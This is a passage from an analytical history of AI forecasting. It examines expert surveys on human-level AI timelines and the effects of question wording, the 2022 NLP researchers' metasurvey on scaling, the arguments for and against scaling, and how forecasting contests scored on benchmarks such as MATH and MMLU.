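Averaging also hides how confident individual respondents were. The 2022 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, which could mean that every respondent thought the chance was 10%, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible. The individual curves varied very widely. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a first report on the results, says that almost every combination of year and probability was more or less endorsed by someone. The aggregate is therefore compatible with a minority of researchers having expected HLMI within a decade.

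Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both depend on the analyst's judgement. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not average the curves but took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that describe a person's curve. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058 instead of 2061. Some respondents answered "never", which a gamma curve cannot represent because it always approaches 100%. For the 2023 survey, the analysts entered these answers as 100 million years.

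Small choices of this kind explain why the same answers to the 2022 survey led to two published dates. Grace published the first report on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed, and gave the aggregate forecast as 37 years, or 2059. Before the next survey, the team made minor changes to its code and improved its data cleaning, which shifted the result to 2060, according to a footnote by Grace and colleagues.

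### How the wording changed the date

The choice of averaging method moved the date by a few years at most. The wording of the question moved it by decades.

Respondents who gave the probability of human-level AI by fixed years consistently implied later dates than those who named the year by which it would have a 50% chance of arriving. In principle the two forms of the question should agree, since both answers describe a point on the same curve. In 2022, Grace found an aggregate of 29 years until a 50% chance among people who named years and 46 among people who gave probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. The organizers did not know which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The 2022 headline figure of 37 years is therefore roughly halfway between the answers of two groups that differed only in the form of the question they received.

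Asking about jobs instead of tasks had an even larger effect. In each survey, the team asked a smaller group a separate set of questions, starting with when machines could fully automate four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. These respondents then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Finally, they estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, which the organizers called full automation of labor.

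In 2016 the aggregate for full automation of labor was 122 years, against 45 for HLMI. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job that consists of those tasks. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Later surveys produced the same contradiction, as the dates in the journal version by Grace and colleagues show. (They give 2136 for 2016, two years earlier than the original analysis.)

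| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labor, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The effect also appears in the plain medians, without fitted curves, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the median respondent to the other question gave a 0.01% chance of full automation in the same period. The median for automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, ten years later than the median for automating every task.

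Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the reason, but they list some candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have taken "automation" to mean that employers would actually replace their workers, although the question asked only whether it would be feasible. Thinking through particular jobs may also have pushed the dates back. That last explanation is plausible, because someone who has just named the hardest job to automate has a difficult case in mind when the general question arrives. (In 2023 the jobs that respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics.)

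Because of these effects, no single date from the surveys represents what researchers believed. It would be equally accurate to report that in the summer of 2022 they expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2060 or by 2164. The surveys also show no consistent direction of opinion before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year closer, but the date for full automation moved 28 years further away.

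Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the questions' wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers on HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Researchers clearly changed their minds in that period, even though neither answer is a reliable guide to when they expected HLMI.

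### What respondents thought would drive progress

A researcher could have expected HLMI in 2060 with or without believing that scale would produce it, so forecast dates don't show which methods researchers expected to work. Some of the surveys included questions more closely related to method.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to choose, from a list, one or more research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%). Neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), which later scaling work combined, also had substantial support. About a third of respondents chose methods that were still completely unknown.

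Respondents to the later surveys estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one of its inputs had been scarcer. In 2016, the median respondent thought that capabilities would have advanced 50% less with half as much progress in algorithms. The median answer was also 50% if the price of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. According to AI Impacts, the figure for hardware had risen to 60% by 2022, the highest of the five inputs, while algorithms stayed at 50% and researcher effort was lowest at 25%.

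So the typical respondent in 2022 already regarded cheap computing as a leading cause of progress, but still put HLMI almost four decades away. These views are compatible, because the questions about the causes of progress covered the past, and a person can believe that computing power brought AI this far without believing that more of it will be enough. In a separate survey, also from 2022, language researchers were asked directly whether more of it would be enough.

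### Checking the short-range answers

The forecasts for 2060 will take time to check. But respondents in 2016 also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a history essay that would earn a high grade. Many of their estimates fell within ten years. The team counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

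Levermore (2023), then at the research organization Rethink Priorities, scored these answers in February 2023. He took the median forecast for each task and checked whether anyone had publicly achieved it. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and he judged that ten had been. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task correspondingly sooner. On this evidence, respondents had judged the overall pace quite well.

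The respondents were less good at picking which tasks would come first, though they showed a little skill. Levermore's published table shows that they gave eight tasks at least a 50% chance, and four of those happened. Of the other 24, six happened. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

The forecasts scored poorly partly because of the scoring method. Respondents had given years for only three probabilities, and Levermore rounded down to the nearest one. If they put a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted their forecast as 10% for any date in between. Six tasks were achieved after a rounded forecast of 10%. Each added 0.81 to the penalty, and together they made up over 70% of the total. Forecasts read off a fitted curve would probably have scored somewhat better.

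The score also depends heavily on who judges which tasks have been achieved. Levermore called his judgements "a little subjective" and gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved. A few months later, Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He agreed with all ten tasks that Levermore had counted as achieved and added the history essay. In Levermore's scoring, that change would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, nearly as bad as answering 50% every time.

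Alexander judged the 2016 respondents very favourably. Their 50% dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six others, so he found no bias in either direction. They had predicted the history essay for 2023, which he graded as exactly right.

He found the 2022 answers to the same questions much less accurate. By the time he wrote, AI had done nine of the tasks, all earlier than the respondents' 50% date. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would do them so soon. AI had already done some of these tasks when the survey went out. For example, the program Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The organizers had kept such tasks so that the two lists would match.

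A respondent who sees a finished task on a list of future ones may suspect a misunderstanding and invent a date. Five other tasks are free of this problem, because Alexander and his judges credited them to ChatGPT, which came out almost four months after the survey closed. These tasks and the respondents' estimates were:

- answering simple factual questions better than an expert, four years
- answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert, five years
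- learning to sort very long lists, five years
- explaining a computer's moves in a game, nine years
- giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer, ten years

The survey's definition of feasible allowed a laboratory up to a year of work. OpenAI needed only months, so the right answer for all five was zero. No respondent outside OpenAI could have known about ChatGPT, but GPT-3 had been public for two years.

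Two of the five tasks, both of which involve answering factual questions, are less clear cases. The organizers had specified that the system must find its answers on the internet and beat an expert who also had internet access. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, so a strict judge would not have passed it on either task. But the definition covered what a laboratory could build within a year, and adding a search tool would have taken less time than that. Even without these two tasks, the estimates of nine and ten years for two of the others would still be far off.

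### Anchoring

Oddly, the group forecast well in 2016 but badly in 2022, when it had six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that in both years respondents may have been choosing a time span that sounded right rather than forecasting a date, such as a few years for something that seems easy, five to ten for something harder, and about fifty for something very hard. He connects this with Platt's law, the observation that people always seem to predict transformative AI about 30 years from the time they are speaking. Müller and Bostrom had noted the same habit in 2016, with a figure of 25 years.

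Comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys tests this idea. If respondents were forecasting a date and had learned nothing new, the date should have stayed the same. If they were repeating the same number of years each time, it should have moved six years later. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. If the idea is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly by luck, because their habitual seven years for a history essay happened to match what followed.

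The main HLMI answers do not fit the pattern. If respondents had repeated the earlier estimate of 45 years, the 2022 answer would have been 2067, but it was 2060. The date for full automation moved 28 years later in six years, whereas repetition would have moved it only six. Anchoring therefore explains the answers for medium-range tasks better than the headline dates, and those tasks are also where respondents could have used their knowledge of the field. The 2022 respondents may also have known little about language models. Researchers who publish at these conferences work on everything from robotics to statistical theory, and the survey asked each of them about only four tasks, chosen at random.

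### AI experts and expert forecasters

The most common objection to these surveys is that expertise in building AI systems does not make someone good at predicting their progress. A long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that nobody can have a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it is a single event that has not happened. It also says that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part in surveys.

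Grace and colleagues anticipated the first objection in 2017. They replied that individual breakthroughs may be unpredictable, but that progress in technologies such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, and that AI researchers could make use of similar regularities. They also argued that combining many forecasts usually works better than picking one forecaster at random. In the later journal version, they conceded that their respondents were "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", that the framing effects counted against the accuracy of the results, and that readers should combine the answers with other evidence. They still considered researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

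The argument from regularity was a good one, and the scaling papers supported it, since loss followed a smooth curve for years. But it supports the survey forecasts only if respondents used the curve, and the 2022 answers on language tasks suggest that most did not. Averaging the answers also has a limit, because it cancels only errors that point in different directions. The wording of a question pushes everyone who reads it the same way, so averaging doesn't remove the error it causes.

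The organizers have a stronger answer to the charge of selection bias. They told invitees little about the subject, offered money, and found similar response rates in most of the groups they compared. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), which responds to critics, argues that people have underrated the method's robustness, partly because the 2022 write-up described the method too briefly. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so they were not mainly enthusiasts with a cause. But this also means that many of them probably formed their opinions as they filled in the form, and people who do that are easily swayed by wording.

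The surveys are good evidence that most machine learning researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, had no settled view that HLMI was close, though they are weak evidence about when it will arrive.

Since 2023, researchers have continued to move their expected dates for human-level AI closer, though the evidence is less uniform. The organizers ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published its results by October 2025, and the April 2026 review still used the 2047 figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half the participants in a separate survey about AI progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. It describes the participants as resembling junior AI professionals with a strong interest in safety. By late 2026 many prominent forecasters and laboratory leaders expected human-level AI within a few years.

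## What language researchers thought of scaling, and of each other's views

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), most of them at New York University, surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops ways for computers to handle human language. They ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, shortly before the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers opened, and asked a more direct question about scaling. Large language models grew partly out of NLP, and NLP researchers knew GPT-3 better than most other academics did. The team published the results that August, three months before ChatGPT came out, as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*

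### Own views and guesses about colleagues

For each of about 30 short statements of opinion, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option but could call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. The published percentages combine "agree" and "weakly agree" and leave out anyone who did not take a side.

After each group of statements, respondents estimated what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each one. They chose from five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the organizers used the midpoint of each range to average the predictions. The idea of asking for these estimates came from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession in the same way. Bourget and Chalmers suggested that the "received wisdom" of a field may rest on what people believe most of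 their colleagues think.

The organizers sought responses from the 6,323 people who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main publications over the previous three years. In all, 480 people completed the survey, including 327 from this target group, or about 5% of it. The organizers advertised on Twitter, on a mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and with flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors and gave $10 to charity for each participant.

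This sample is weaker than those of the machine learning surveys, whose organizers wrote to everyone on a list. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people from the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Over a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 73% worked in universities. A result such as 17% could be off by about four points either way by chance alone, and these biases could add to the error. The survey also shows little about opinion inside the few companies building the largest models.

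### What the answers meant

The table gives the main results as they appear in the peer-reviewed version by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
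| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
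| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

The 17% agreed with a much stronger claim than that scaling would keep working. The statement held that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be sufficient to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Someone who expected scale to solve nine problems out of ten, and a new idea to solve the tenth, had to disagree. So did someone who expected rapid progress from scale combined with new training methods, which is roughly what followed. Only the time frame made the statement easier to accept, since it allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century.

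Many of the people who rejected the statement still expected a lot from large models. Of those who took a side, 57% called recent large-scale models significant steps toward AGI. At most 17 of those 57 percentage points can come from people who also agreed with the scaling statement. So at least 40% or so thought that large models were an important part of the route to AGI but would not be enough. (The figure is approximate because slightly different people took a side on each statement.)

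The even split on understanding was also over a narrow claim, that some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". A person could agree with that and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement concerned models that also learn from images or other sensory data.

The catastrophe statement is easy to agree with, unlike the one on scaling. Respondents had only to think a disaster "plausible", so someone who put the chance at 2% could reasonably agree. The disaster could also come from a crude program with control over weapons, not only from a superhuman one. The 36% who agreed therefore didn't necessarily expect a catastrophe, but their answers do show that the worry was common among academics in the field before ChatGPT.

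### How respondents misjudged one another

Respondents' average estimate of how many colleagues believed in scaling was 30 percentage points too high. Part of this gap comes from how predictions were scored. The lowest possible answer counted as 10% and the highest as 90%, so uncertainty pulled the average toward the middle, and people guessing at random would have averaged 50%. Across the whole survey, actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, but average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%.

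The same effect makes respondents' predictions look more accurate on evenly split questions. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew AGI and understanding were controversial, because predictions on both closely matched the actual answers. But on understanding, random guesses would have matched just as well. The prediction for nuclear-level catastrophe is more impressive, because it was within a percentage point of the actual answer, which was well below 50%.

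Respondents also underestimated how much their colleagues valued linguistics, and the pull toward the middle cannot explain this error. Half of respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some problems, and 61% expected linguistics or cognitive science to influence a leading system by 2030. The average predictions were 38% and 42%, whereas a pull toward the middle would have left both at 50% or above. Since respondents really did misjudge their colleagues' views on linguistics, much of the error about scaling was likely real too.

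The sample was skewed, but probably not by enough to make the predictions right. For 47% of the whole target group to have agreed with the scaling statement, about 49% of the people who did not take part would have had to agree, nearly three times the rate among participants.

Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of the newest large models did not reflect what most of the field thought. Social media and invited talks give prominent people's views more weight than their numbers justify. A researcher who misjudges what the majority thinks may avoid a topic for fear of hostile reviewers, or waste effort defending a position that most readers already hold.

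The error also matters for anyone using documents to reconstruct what researchers thought. A 2022 email saying that half the field thought scaling would solve everything would be authentic but wrong. People's statements about their own beliefs are better evidence than their statements about other people's.

### The case for scaling

A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which generalized from seventy years of AI research. He described the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that used far more computation, through search or learning, overtook the specialized ones. Sutton expected this to continue because computation kept getting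 cheaper.

Sutton's essay gives no dates and does not mention language models. Its claim about method has held up well, but a breakthrough in 2045 would have fit it equally well. His explanation, that computation keeps getting cheaper, fits less well, because most of the growth in training compute after 2012 came from developers spending more. Michael and colleagues cite the essay when they suggest that NLP researchers may not have accepted its lesson as fully as they think.

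When GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen made a bolder argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the idea that, once researchers have a suitable type of network, they need only train larger and larger versions for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Branwen has edited the page since, so not every sentence on it is evidence of what anyone thought in 2020.

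The argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text. It first learns letter frequencies and spelling, which removes most of the error. The remaining mistakes involve grammar, facts and the logic of a story, such as whether a character is still alive. These mistakes are rare, so correcting them hardly changes the average error. Gwern estimates that a model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name would beat one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. If this is right, the last small reductions in error require something close to reasoning, and a model that keeps improving at prediction will have to acquire it.

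Before GPT-3, Gwern had not found this argument convincing and had expected diminishing returns from scale by the time models reached 100 billion parameters. Gwern extended OpenAI's fitted curve to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute and calculated that the loss would fall from 1.73 to 1.24. The essay states that Gwern did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

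A unit error in the calculation makes the essay's case look weaker than it is. Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In GPT-3's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. The projected fall of 28% would therefore be slightly larger than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, although the essay presents it as smaller.

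Gwern was right that larger models would keep gaining abilities, but wrong about how companies would respond. Gwern's 2020 essay called an arms race unlikely and argued that Google's laboratories lacked the conviction to compete. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* named DeepMind and Google Brain among the laboratories prioritizing scaling. It also predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a note added later, Gwern calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's success pushed the companies into releasing their models.

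In May 2022, the month the metasurvey opened, Gwern also wrote that "scaling is still a minority paradigm" and that many of its opponents wrongly saw themselves as the powerless minority. Gwern was writing about deep learning researchers in general, but this description fits the metasurvey's results better than the respondents' own predictions did.

### The case against

Most of the best-known critics did not predict that models would stop improving. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) questioned whether models could understand language. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language, and understanding as working out that intent. They argued that a language model cannot learn this relation, however much text it is trained on, because it encounters only the expressions.

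They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting the replies, and then starts impersonating one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never learned what object the word "stick" refers to.

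The central claim follows largely from the definition of meaning, so no benchmark score could refute it. Bender and Koller discuss a case in which translation programs trained only on separate texts in each language match programs trained on human translations. They grant that this would seem to contradict their claim, but suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

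The paper does make some claims that could be tested on later models. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers such as seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. GPT-3 was such a system, and OpenAI had already reported that it could add two-digit numbers correctly after a few worked examples when the paper appeared in July 2020. ChatGPT is a poor test of the main argument because OpenAI also trained it on people's ratings, and Bender and Koller accepted that training on more than plain text could teach a system some meaning.

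The paper was well regarded in the field. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long reply by Julian Michael, notes that the paper won an award at the 2020 ACL conference. Michael later led the metasurvey, so one of its organizers had already publicly taken a side.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is even less of a forecast that scaling would fail. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) were mainly worried about the harms of large models: their energy use, the prejudices in unfiltered web text, and readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent output. They repeated that language models do not understand language. But they also observed that Transformers had kept benefiting from more parameters and data, and correctly expected models to keep growing as long as size went with better performance. They argued that researchers should consider the costs first, and a very capable model can still be too costly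 or harmful to build.

Of these critics, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, came closest to predicting a halt. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022) begins with a failed forecast by Hinton, who said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, it had not replaced a single one.

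Marcus then argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, that scaling laws are observations which might not last, and that AI would need hybrid systems combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software. He also wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", citing DeepMind's finding that larger models improved little on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

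That last claim fared badly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 five months later, and it scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark. Marcus has since emphasized the longer-term argument. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. In his newsletter, he argued that the need for "test-time compute", or letting a model work longer on each answer, confirmed that new techniques were necessary. He wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had always known scaling "couldn't last forever".

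Marcus has a point, since much of the progress after GPT-4 came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. But those stages are also deep learning, and the essay's title said that deep learning was hitting a wall. Whether he was right about hybrids depends on what counts as one. He counted AlphaGo because it combined neural networks with a search procedure, and by that broad definition a language model that writes and runs programs would probably count too.

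*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post by a less famous doubter on the discussion site LessWrong, predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". The prediction about smartness is hard to judge, but the one about reasoning was wrong, since later models could write working software.

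### How researchers remember it

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of the field. They spoke more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the magazine selected and edited their remarks, so the article is much better evidence of how they saw events in retrospect than of what they expected at the time.

Several researchers describe GPT-3, not ChatGPT, as the real shock. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, recalls trying it on the subjects of his students' dissertations and realizing that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts, of Stanford, set out to show colleagues that GPT-3 was a "party trick" and had to admit that it was not. According to Sam Bowman, another of the metasurvey's organizers, people had assumed before GPT-3 that Transformers would not get much better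 than BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without breakthroughs. He checked the results that researchers submitted to a public benchmark and noticed that more and more of the gains came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale.

Bowman also recalls that the people in industry who worked on scaling had little contact with academic NLP. If he is right, this helps explain why academics misjudged how common belief in scaling was. Liam Dugan, then a new doctoral student, read the survey on his phone at the Dublin conference and thought of the scaling enthusiasts, "They sound like nutcases." The survey itself may have added to the misjudgement, because respondents who see an extreme position on an official-looking list may assume that many people hold it.

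Bender's recollection conflicts with Gwern's 2020 description of Google. She says that Timnit Gebru, then a researcher there, saw colleagues constantly pushing to build a bigger model than OpenAI's. Bender gave this second-hand account years later, but Gwern was also judging from outside the company.

Five months before ChatGPT's release, most survey respondents had called large models a significant step toward AGI, and 86% had expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. Callison-Burch says of ChatGPT, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." That is fair about the product, whose popularity surprised OpenAI too, but it overstates how little the field expected. Researchers seem to have been less prepared for the speed. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, remembers that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day,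 and that someone at a conference the following week asked whether it would be the field's last.

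## Forecasts that were later scored

Forecasting contests are stricter than surveys, where respondents lose nothing by being wrong and few expect anyone to check. The organizer fixes the question, the deadline and the source of the answer in advance. Participants state probabilities, and those who are most accurate win money. Several contests held between 2019 and 2022 included questions about AI, and many of the deadlines have now passed.

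### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, and 60 to 70 people took part.

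Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, without answer choices, and MMLU is the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognize what is happening in a video. The last benchmark, a version of the image collection CIFAR-10, measures robustness, or how often a program still classifies pictures correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

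| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The largest miss was on MATH, a benchmark that Steinhardt's own research group had created. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise about 6 points in the first year, but it rose 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. The benchmark's paper had observed that scores were rising very slowly with model size, so real progress would take better algorithms and not just scale. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), a newsletter article on how well experts had anticipated the technology, reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%.

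The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Steinhardt dates its release to 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and Planned Obsolescence dates it to the day before. Until then the best published score was still about 7%, so if the deadline had been a week earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the timing of the release does not explain the error in the same people's forecast for June 2023. They had predicted 21%, and by then the best score was 69.6%, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023).

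The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had published three months earlier. Its gain came from balancing model size and training data better, so a forecaster who looked only at compute growth would have missed it.

Two of the four results fell outside their 90% forecast ranges. If the results were independent and the ranges well calibrated, the chance of two or more misses would be 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5%. But the results were not independent, since both misses concerned language models in the same year, so they are closer to one error than two. The robustness result fell short of its forecast, so the participants did not underestimate everything. Steinhardt found that combination worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while robustness, which matters for safety, was not.

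### Whether the contest was a fair test

Spread over all participants and years, the prizes came to about $20 per question, too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software also capped the width of forecasts on some questions, so participants who were very unsure could not always enter a wide enough range. Most participants had more experience with geopolitics than with machine learning.

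Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who took part, thought the cap made little difference on MATH. He had not used the full width it allowed, and he was 90% sure that, even with better software, he would have put the chance of a score as high as 50.3% below 5%. On MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that the result fell outside his range because of the cap.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. They earned a high hourly rate and used software that let them draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3%, a level that Minerva reached in 2022. This is good evidence that low pay and clumsy software were not the main problem, though it is not quite independent, because Lifland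 belonged to Samotsvety and may have shared its members' intuitions.

In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) writes that he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He also gave too little weight to how quickly models had improved on earlier language benchmarks. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, one of those benchmarks, in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed to an even closer precedent, the LAMBADA benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, almost exactly as happened on MATH. Evans acknowledged that he was speaking in hindsight, but the LAMBADA scores were public in 2021, and anyone who had looked up a few such histories would have had reason to forecast a much wider range.

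### What researchers would have predicted

Steinhardt believed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. His best evidence was that he had found their forecasts for MATH surprisingly high in 2021. He wrote of the 2025 figure, "I'm not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%." He also thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and some of his students thought the difference was large. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

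All of this rests on one professor's written surprise and his impression of his colleagues, rather than on any measurement. He partly took it back a year later, after seeing formal forecasts from AI experts that were better than the generalists'. He suggested that experts who volunteer forecasts may be unusually good at it, but also that he had earlier been judging his colleagues by remarks in hallways, and people think harder when they sit down to produce a number with a little money at stake. If he is right, casual remarks from before 2022 make researchers look more sceptical of progress than they would have been after an hour's thought.

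### The Persuasion Tournament

The formal forecasts came mostly from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized it, recruited 169 people. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts, though one of the institute's own summaries reverses the two numbers. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that had to write down the best arguments for higher and lower numbers.

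By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The Olympiad question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

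| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The percentages for test scores are probably the chances that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A forecaster who is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic will give such an outcome a 50% chance on average, not 100%, because the actual score is as likely to land in the upper half of the forecast as in the lower half. By that standard, the experts were nearly right about QuALITY and moderately too cautious about MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters were too cautious about all three tests, and both groups were far too cautious about the Olympiad.

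The superforecasters were wrong partly because they had not kept up with the news. In the first round, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt's explanation is that they had missed Minerva. They raised the forecast in the final round, and one participant cited the Hypermind result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the 9.3% in the table shows that they did not raise it enough.

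Public forecasts leave out some of the best-informed opinion of late 2022 because some people with inside knowledge could not share it. One participant in both contests wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

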